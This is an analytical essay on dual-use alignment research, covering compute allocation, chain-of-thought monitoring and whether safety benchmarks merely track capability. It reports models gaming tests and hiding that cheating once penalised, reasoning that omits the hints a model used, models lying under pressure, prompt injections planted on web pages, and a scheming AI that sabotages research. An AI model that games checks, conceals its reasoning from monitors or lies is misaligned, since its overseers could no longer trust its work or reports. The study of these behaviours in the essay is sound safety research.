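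Before H3, a participant in a forum argument had demanded a single example of interpretability leading to a major advance in capabilities, and said there were almost none. An alignment researcher who wrote about H3 in 2023 considered it a real example, but doubted that the new designs would ever be the best available. A commenter added that no such advance had yet lasted as models grew.

That judgement now looks only partly right. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly alternate attention with layers that need less compute and keep a running summary. Nemotron-H uses Mamba layers, and Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet layers, whose forgetting mechanism comes from Mamba's successor, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). But attention still performs the function of induction heads. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds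 that in these mixed models attention still looks things up in the earlier text, while the other layers help determine what it looks for.

It is unclear how much interpretability contributed to this. State space models and the second toy test both predate the work on induction heads. That work gave designers a reason to think the toy tests mattered for language, which probably saved them some time. Without it, they might well have found the same weakness by noticing that their models couldn't repeat a name from the previous page.

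### Training on what a detector reads

Lie detectors like the imaginary one in the discussion of conversion costs now exist. People have mostly used them to monitor models or steer their answers, but Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used them to train a model to make fewer things up.

The researchers began with Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. A stronger model with web search checked the factual claims in Gemma's answers, and small networks called probes learned to predict the verdicts from Gemma's internal activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma either kept, withdrew or corrected it. Other probes scored the withdrawal or correction, and the score served as a reward. Each score cost about a ninetieth as much as having the stronger model check the same thing.

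The complete system made things up 58 per cent less often than the original model and did about as well on standard tests. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model becoming more accurate. Another 13 came from fixing the flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting the fixes while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Using the probes to monitor the original model, with no new training, reduced made-up claims by roughly 31 per cent, so a company could get about half the benefit from monitoring, the detector's intended use.

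To make the detector harder to fool, the Goodfire team ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't earn rewards by changing its own internal activations. It could still learn to write false corrections that the probes score highly. The probes remained useful for picking the trained model's best attempts, which is encouraging, but honest mistakes about history or biology are easier to detect than deliberate deception.

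This conversion also took market share from the rival method of paying a large model to check every claim. If probes make training on factual accuracy ninety times cheaper, companies will do more of it.

### Rewarding correct steps

Process supervision rewards a model for each correct step in its reasoning instead of only for a correct final answer. Suppose a model has to find 15 per cent of 80. It writes that 10 per cent is 9 and 5 per cent is 3, then adds them to get 12. Both percentages are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the answer is right. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces both mistakes, while process supervision penalises them.

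Feedback on each step of a model's reasoning is meant to make the model reason in ways that people have checked and approved. A model judged only on its final answer may learn any method that gets the answer right, including one its developers would reject if they saw it. The same feedback also benefits capabilities, because a model learns more from being told which step went wrong than from being told only that it failed. Nobody has to adapt the method for this use, so the conversion cost is zero. The training itself takes more work, since a solution with 20 steps needs 20 judgements instead of one.

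*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, cites OpenAI's o1 as its strongest evidence that process supervision improves both safety and capabilities. This 2024 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it did about four times better than its predecessor on a hard test of resisting users' attempts to get around safety rules. A reply pointed out that OpenAI's public documents don't state whether o1's training rewarded individual steps. Without that information, o1 is not evidence about process supervision. The post also mentions earlier experiments in narrower settings that found gains in both safety and capabilities, and these are a better basis for the claim.

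In the areas where process supervision looked most useful, companies can also train models more cheaply by checking only the final result. Prasad and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has done especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check that result easily. A company that wants only correct answers may have no reason to pay for checks on the steps, and it will lose the safety benefit without noticing any loss in the product. Research on process supervision therefore clearly serves both safety and capabilities, but it is a doubtful example of companies adopting a safety method because it is profitable.

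### The results that nobody converted

Most research on adversarial robustness has not been used to improve capabilities. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the image so slightly that people see no difference. Researchers defend against this by generating such images during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. This takes extra computation and usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, so a company that doesn't expect attacks has little reason to do it. Steiner counted dozens of robustness papers, but people who argue about dual-use research keep citing RLHF and H3.

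People mostly hear about the alignment results that were converted to capabilities use, because there is usually nothing to tell about the rest. Suppose companies converted ten alignment results in a decade. People would repeat the same ten stories whether researchers had published 50 results or 1,000, although the conversion rate would be 20 per cent with 50 and 1 per cent with 1,000. A funder therefore can't use the cases above to estimate how likely the next project is to be converted.

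Some conversions also go unreported. H3 became a well-known example because its designers published their work and said where the idea came from, but a company that uses an interpretability tool to find a fault in its training has no reason to announce it. Researchers also sometimes credit an inspiration they didn't need, so published acknowledgements can overstate its influence.

The same problem affects estimates of how long a conversion takes. Anyone who judged RLHF for language models by the 2017 prototype would have called it a failure, and some of today's unused results may be at that stage. To estimate the real conversion rate, someone would have to trace what happened to every alignment paper from a year such as 2018, or to a random sample of them.

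Even that rate might mislead if a few conversions cause most of the harm. If one project in a hundred brings dangerous AI six weeks closer and the others have no effect, the average project brings it about ten hours closer. Most projects could easily justify that. But the average doesn't justify funding a particular proposal if the funder has reason to think it is the next RLHF.

### The negative alignment tax

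The alignment tax is the extra resources needed to align an AI system, plus any performance lost. Ouyang and colleagues wanted this tax to be low because companies might not adopt a method with a high one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and calls for methods that make a system more capable because they align it. Companies would adopt such methods even if they cared nothing about safety. On this view, the use of RLHF for capabilities was good news, since every leading laboratory now uses a method that came from alignment research.

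The post reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers with grants, in which about 70 per cent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. They expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work than the survey found.

Whether the evidence shows that RLHF has a negative alignment tax depends on the measure. The post quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that alignment training improved large models and hurt only those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. But the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests, even after its team had reduced the losses. Users still preferred it to GPT-3, so its tax was negative by that measure.

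One commenter objected that RLHF raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that customers pay for the helpfulness. The commenter expected the model to become more useful if raters ignored harmlessness. Training for harmlessness would then have a positive alignment tax, hidden by the profits from training for helpfulness. A company could test this by training one copy of its model on both kinds of rating and another on helpfulness alone.

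Another commenter distinguished how much alignment work improves today's products from how much harder it is to build the nearest friendly AI than the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work can improve every product on sale while friendly AI remains much harder to build. The post's reply accepts the distinction but argues that a sufficiently profitable method could still draw companies towards friendly AI. This could happen if the profitable method also prevents a takeover. RLHF is profitable, but nobody has shown that it would stop a very capable system from hiding its aims, and a company whose customers are satisfied has no commercial reason to keep looking for a method that would.

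## Capabilities and compute results turned to alignment use

Computer chips are easier to convert from capabilities to alignment use than almost any idea is. The same GPU can train a chatbot and then test a lie detector without any change to the hardware. But the people who control the chips may want them for something else, and alignment researchers may have no experiments ready to run.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

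In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got anything close to that. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

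The team doesn't seem to have lacked experiments to run. It had about 25 people, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back their more ambitious ideas. They did publish experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to AI agents.

The pledge was also vague. According to the same source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company. In the original announcement, OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but it described their task as aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety.

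Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would soon have been a much smaller share of its total, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips (a standard AI chip) in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips, or 1.2 per cent of the 2025 figure. If the promise meant 5 per cent a year, the share is 0.3 per cent. The real shares could be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. A funder negotiating such a pledge should ask for a share of whatever compute the company has each year.

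### How laboratories divide their chips

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development (R&D) compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate is part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for the public to track what AI companies are doing. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose compute partly because it is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. The estimate is self-reported and covers only one week, though the company plans to let outside evaluators check such numbers.

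Counting published papers would be a worse measure. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the leading laboratories rarely publish work that improves their best models, which makes safety look like a larger part of their research than it is.

The 6 per cent also depends on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their chips, and it classes any work that advances capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Under that rule, most compute spent on RLHF would count as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer a rule that is too broad, because companies would relabel their work to avoid a narrower one. They don't think a perfect classification is feasible (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*). These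 rules suit a regulator who wants to slow capabilities down, but a funder looking for dual-use research would find most of it labelled as capabilities work.

A laboratory could probably give alignment researchers many more chips without cancelling a model, because the final training runs of released models seem to use only a small share of R&D compute. Epoch AI reports that those runs took 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, and that the share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies. It also reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users.

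How much good the chips would do depends on whether people have ideas to test on them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress in AI software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose Anthropic doubles safety's share from 6 to 12 per cent without hiring anyone, the same formula holds for safety research, and all the other R&D is capabilities work. Safety research would go 37 per cent faster, since 2^0.45 is about 1.37. Capabilities research's share would fall from 94 to 88 per cent, slowing it by about 3 per cent. Safety's gain would be so much larger than capabilities' loss only because safety starts with such a small share.

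The weakest assumption is that safety research benefits as much from extra compute as capabilities research does. Anthropic cautions, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less compute than training leading models, so its share of compute doesn't measure the total effort. If the exponent for safety were 0.2 instead of 0.45, doubling its compute would speed it up by only 15 per cent. If the researchers had no experiments waiting for compute, doubling it would not speed up their work at all.

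The effect of giving safety research more chips also depends on who gives them up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from capabilities research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking them from customers does not. In a version where going at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, taking chips from customers early on cuts the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also took chips from capabilities research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how much a unit of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. A more useful result for judging pledges is that committing compute before anyone knows which safety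 methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

Researchers outside the companies have far fewer chips. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives safety researchers free use of 80 A100s, an older and slower chip than the H100. Even if an A100 were as fast as an H100, OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would be more than 20,000 times the cluster's.

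### Four examples of compute research

The forum question suggested that some compute research might be useless for alignment. Four ordinary projects can test this. The first is a faster training kernel, a small program that carries out one of the operations a GPU repeats during training. The others are a cheaper way to run trained models, a study of how performance changes as models grow, and a chip that can attest what it ran by producing a record an outsider can check.

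| Project | Cost of turning it to alignment | Likely first user | Verdict with that user | User who would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training kernel | Near zero once public | A company training large models | Mostly capabilities | An alignment team that has to repeat large training runs |
| Cheaper inference | Low | A company serving customers and training by reinforcement learning | Mostly capabilities | A team running monitors on AI agents |
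| Scaling study | Low, mainly new analysis | A company planning its next model | Mostly capabilities | A government estimating when dangerous abilities will arrive |
| Chip that attests what it ran | High, since it needs auditors and an agreement to enforce | A cloud customer worried about privacy | Close to neutral | An auditor checking a limit on capabilities research |

The faster kernel is the result most likely to be useless for alignment. It would save a few days for a charity that fine-tunes small models on 80 chips, while a company could use it to train a larger model for the same money. But it would help alignment more in a situation that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). If ordinary training turned out to produce models that scheme against their developers, alignment researchers would have to try many different ways of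 training a model from scratch. Those experiments could soon need a great deal of compute, and a faster kernel would shorten them.

How much more efficient inference helps safety monitoring depends on which models it applies to. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models. If a new method halves the compute needed to run every model, the overhead stays at about 20 per cent, but if it halves only the compute needed for the monitors, the overhead falls to about 10 per cent and a company has less reason to switch them off. A funder could therefore favour efficiency research on the kind of model that does the monitoring. However, reinforcement learning also needs models to write enormous numbers of answers, so almost any saving on inference reduces the compute needed for training too.

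It is harder to control how a scaling study is used, because anyone can read it. The same curve can help a government prepare for a dangerous ability and convince a company that a larger model is worth buying. The study's net effect depends on which of them would act differently after reading it.

The attesting chip could improve lead time by making a slowdown enforceable, though it doesn't make any system more aligned. Dean and Larsen's scheme relies on companies logging their workloads and auditors checking the logs. A chip that produced its own records would make those logs harder to falsify. Without an agreement to enforce, the chip has little use for alignment.

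So each of the four can help alignment if the right people use it, though the kernel is nearly useless for alignment while companies are its main users. Calling a piece of compute research useless for alignment is a prediction about who will use it. A funder can sometimes change who uses compute research more cheaply by buying chips for alignment groups than by choosing different research.

### Reasoning that people can read

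Converting some capabilities results to alignment use takes almost no compute. In 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues gave a Google model eight worked examples so that it would write out its steps before answering (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). It then solved 57 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 18 per cent. AI companies later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at much greater length.

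These researchers had models write out their steps to get better answers, but the steps also let people see part of how a model reached its answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without writing a working program. They used an older and weaker model, GPT-4o, to look for the cheating. It caught 95 per cent of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it could see only the actions. Using the written reasoning for monitoring cost little more than running GPT-4o, because the cheating model often wrote out its plan in plain English.

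A transcript without suspicious plans is much weaker evidence, because a model's reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as metadata containing the answer. When a model had evidently used a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

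The two results are more compatible than they seem, because a model can copy a hint without writing out any reasoning but can't as easily plan a long piece of cheating that way. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. If a harmful task is hard enough that the model has to write out its steps, a monitor can read them. That protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

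Models might also learn to control what they write in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested this by giving models instructions such as to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7 per cent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 per cent in its final answers. This is reassuring about that model, which is now more than a year old, but less so about the effects of training, because training can produce habits that a model couldn't adopt on request.

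Baker and colleagues saw one such habit develop. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They suggest that companies may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training on the reasoning text, even where that training would improve the model. The imaginary lie detector had the same weakness, because a company could ruin it by training against it.

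This makes readable reasoning an unusually fragile example of a capabilities result used for alignment. Alignment researchers got it with almost no extra work, as a by-product of capabilities research, and a company could remove it just as easily, for example by switching to a design that reasons in numbers nobody can read. A funder who wants to keep it might do more good by funding research on how much such a switch would reduce safety than by funding another monitor.

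### Extra computation and hostile prompts

Longer reasoning can also make models harder to manipulate. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much computation the models used for each answer. In one test, the attacker added text to an arithmetic problem telling the model to answer 42. In another, the attacker planted instructions on web pages that the model read while looking something up.

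In many of these tests, the share of successful attacks fell close to zero as the model reasoned for longer, although the team hadn't trained it against the attacks. Training on examples of attacks tends to reduce accuracy, but here the same extra computation could improve both the model's answers and its resistance to attacks. Converting the result to safety use therefore means waiting longer for answers and paying more for computation.

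Extra reasoning helped much less with requests where the rules left room for argument, because an attacker could look for a wording that the rules seemed to allow. Some attacks also got the model to stop thinking early or spend its time on pointless reasoning.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found another problem. The OpenAI experiments had hidden the model's reasoning from the attacker. If the attacker can access the reasoning, longer reasoning gives more chances for harmful content to appear in it, and the model becomes less robust as it thinks for longer. Hiding the reasoning to prevent this conflicts with the wish to let people read it. A company can avoid most of the conflict by showing the reasoning to auditors and monitors but not to the public, but then outside researchers can't study it.

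Resistance to attacks keeps a model doing what its developers intended when an attacker tries to hijack it. It is much weaker evidence about a model whose own aims are wrong, because that model could use the extra computation to pursue them.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Improvements in AI's mathematics and programming have made formal verification, a very demanding kind of safety work, more practical. Formal verification proves that a program has some property on every input the proof covers, while testing only shows that it behaves well on the inputs somebody tried. A computer checks each step of the proof. People have rarely used formal verification because it takes so long. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

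In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before the property was true. The proofs vary in how much they cover. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. That guarantee is useful but much narrower than a proof that the library is secure.

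The obvious alignment use of verified software libraries is containing AI agents. Agents in 2026 have broken into real computer systems during tests, and each verified library removes some of the flaws they could exploit. Security teams can use the same proofs without adapting them, so once a proof exists, the work of converting it to alignment use is mostly switching to the verified library.

Most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but a person has to read the statement being proved and decide whether it rules out the attacks that matter. Programmers have agreed on suitable statements for memory errors for decades, but nobody knows how to write one that means "this model pursues what its users intend", so Claude can't yet apply its skill at proofs to that question.

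### AI systems as alignment researchers

The largest possible conversion is to have capable AI systems do alignment research themselves. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. To produce the estimate, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories and had copies of Claude rate how far AI had automated each one. The figure covers model development in general, so it doesn't measure how much alignment research Claude leads.

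The best direct evidence is still the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents did much better than two human researchers, though on a problem that a computer could score.

Carrying out the experiments is becoming easier than deciding exactly what they should test. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, predicted in March that AI would take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. Turning a vague worry into a precise question is harder to automate. For example, someone has to define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing. An AI can suggest 20 definitions in a minute, but a person still has to judge which one captures the worry. Africa expected AI to make this work about twice as fast, with no larger change within 18 months, but acknowledged that the evidence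 on this is thin.

Carlsmith explains why checking is so important. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI on their judgements, or at least keep adjusting it until its work improves. If they can't, the AI may learn to cheat the test or to flatter the reviewer, or it may hand over research that nobody knows what to make of. He divides research by how people check it:

- In some work a number goes up or down, such as how well a model predicts text. Capabilities research has many such numbers. Alignment has a few, such as how often a model cheats.
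- In what he calls normal science, people run experiments and argue about what the results mean, but further experiments can settle many of the arguments. Much of alignment research is like this, including most work on interpretability.
- In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue about it. Examples are theories of agency and overall plans for making superintelligence safe.

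Conceptual work has the worst record, as is clear from how long philosophers have disagreed. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that, without much more conceptual work, people can build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts. Someone who thinks alignment needs a new theory will disagree, and will expect checking to take far more effort.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to quantify how much AI can speed up safety research compared with capabilities research. It rates five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that affect the speed-up. The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. The ratings are rough, since they combine the author's judgement after about a week's work with the judgements of three AI models.

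The safety areas average 3.4 for quality of feedback, meaning how easily researchers can tell whether they are succeeding, while the capabilities areas average 7.5. If safety had the same feedback as capabilities and nothing else changed, its total would rise from 5.21 to 6.39, nearly closing the gap with capabilities. Safety is also rated as less held back by a lack of compute. If these ratings are roughly right, more compute would help alignment research less than better ways of checking it would.

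One commenter thought the ratings underestimate how slow capabilities research will become. Once AI systems can do tasks that take a week, researchers will need to run them for a week to find out how good they are, unless someone finds a quicker test. Many alignment experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. This would narrow the gap mainly for experiments, since a long philosophical argument is no easier to check when the AI writes it quickly.

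By Amdahl's law, if people spend a fifth of a project judging the results, an AI that does everything else instantly makes the project only five times faster. The real gain may be smaller, because reviewers often have to examine an AI's work more closely than a human colleague's. They can usually assume that a colleague was trying to do good research but, as Carlsmith notes, they often lack that assurance about an AI.

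AI can also do some of the checking. People can break a hard judgement into smaller ones and have AI systems help with each, or train a fast model to imitate slow, careful review. Carlsmith's main hope is to first automate the alignment research that experiments can test, then use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. Interpretability and experiments on how models behave in new situations might then show whether an AI that works honestly on checkable problems also works honestly on the others.

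This plan is most vulnerable to a scheming AI, which could do excellent work wherever people can check it and sabotage only the conceptual research. Its good record would then lead people to trust its conceptual research too. They would therefore also need evidence about its aims, which is what they wanted the research to provide.

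## Measuring whether safety scores rise with capabilities

Most of the numbers a funder would need are guesses, but researchers can measure how existing AI systems score on safety and capabilities tests. If more capable models nearly always score higher on a safety test, someone who reports a higher score may only have built a more capable model.

Researchers can check whether safety scores rise with capabilities by plotting many models' safety scores against their general capability and fitting a line through the points. The line gives the expected safety score at each level of capability. Under this test, a method counts as progress on safety only if it lifts a model above the line.

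### Moving up the line and moving off it

An early example, from 2022, used image classifiers. It measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and safety by anomaly detection, the ability to recognize images unlike anything in the training data.

An anomaly detector scores each image by how unusual it is. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 per cent.

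More accurate classifiers tended to be better at spotting anomalies, but extrapolating the trend to perfect accuracy, which no classifier reached, gives an AUROC of only about 88 per cent. At that level, a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph, if shown 100 pairs of one normal and one anomalous image, would still rate the normal image as more anomalous in about 12 of them. This suggests that people who want near-perfect anomaly detection have to work on it directly.

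The following example uses invented numbers and a line that also ends at 88:

expected AUROC = 48 + 0.4 × accuracy

| Method | Accuracy, % | AUROC, % | AUROC expected from the line | Distance above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 75 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| More training data | 85 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| New anomaly detector, same classifier | 75 | 81 | 78 | +3 |
| New training method | 80 | 82 | 80 | +2 |
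| Very cautious classifier | 70 | 77 | 76 | +1 |

More training data raises AUROC by 4 points, but only by moving the classifier up the line. The new detector raises AUROC by just 3 points but moves the classifier above the line, so it is better safety research. Although the cautious classifier is also above the line, it is worse than the original at both tasks, and few companies would want it.

The new training method is dual-use. Under the trend-line test, it gets credit for 2 points of AUROC, although it also adds 5 points of accuracy. The test subtracts the safety gain that usually comes with greater capability, but it doesn't count the capability gain against the method. A funder would still need the ratio test or an estimate of lead time to decide whether the safety gain justified the capability gain.

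### Half of the safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such trends in language models. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models had 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

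The team reduced each model's general capability to a single number in three steps:

1. They collected its scores on 12 benchmarks, which covered subjects such as common sense, school mathematics and medicine.
2. They rescaled each benchmark so that the scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. This stops a benchmark from dominating just because its scores are more spread out.
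3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. That sum is the model's capabilities score.

This one number explained 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results and 78 per cent in the base models'. Among the chat models, it ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The team then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The team called any correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of about 0.82, and the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

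These are the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on scalable oversight | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.78; 0.89 |
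| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI; AdvGLUE | 0.82; 0.66 |
| Avoiding social bias | CrowS-Pairs; Discrim-Eval; BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 0.29; 0.33; −0.37 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

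Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with the capabilities score, and correlations with training compute were similar. More capable models almost inevitably score as less safe on WMDP, because the benchmark counts correct answers about dangerous subjects as unsafe and capable models know more about most subjects.

How closely a safety score tracks capabilities can depend as much on the formula as on the topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with the chat models' accuracy, while another, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

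Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 85 per cent confidence. Its Brier score is 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.06. A lower score is better, so the second model ranks well ahead despite its worse calibration. RMS calibration error ranks their calibration correctly, with 0 for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

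Ren and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on verbal arguments to predict whether a safety topic is separate from capabilities. Their best evidence comes from two tests of image classifiers, both called adversarial robustness, which a funder who knew only the topic would have treated alike. One test uses unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy. The other uses images that an attacker has changed slightly, and its correlation with ordinary accuracy was −0.42.

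But the team gave plausible arguments on each side and did not ask anyone to forecast the correlations, so they didn't measure how well an informed person could have predicted them. They also noticed that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capabilities, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave did not. This pattern might have helped a forecaster, but the team warned readers not to rely on it without measurements. Most later results have fitted it.

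"Safetywashing" recommends that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities, that designers look for safety properties with low correlations, and that companies claim safety progress only when a model's safety has improved by more than its capabilities would predict. It also urges researchers to work on problems that will remain as models get larger, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway. The most useful warning for funders may be that researchers applying for safety grants have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work.

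### Newer models

All the language models in *Safetywashing* are now at least two years old. Later studies have mostly found that models don't automatically behave better as they become more capable.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement, then asked it about the same fact several times without pressure to find out what it believed. They counted the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. Part of the negative trend may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief about a question can't be counted as lying about it, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.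 Even so, knowing more hadn't made the most capable models honest. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent.

*PropensityBench* (2025) examined how readily models turn to dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) reports how some of the newest models respond to human-rights scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.58 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.05 points higher on avoiding harm.

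The largest recent study found that some safety benchmarks still measure capabilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same safety topic, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they refuse harmless ones were clear exceptions. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

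Scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark, can reflect how well a model reasons as well as how biased it is. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark for which companies publish results with a new model.

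For AI agents, the trend depends on which kind of safety the test covers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Across 20 or 21 models, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. When the team roughly doubled the number of models for the two safety measures, the correlation changed to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and to 0.34 for resistance to jailbreaks.

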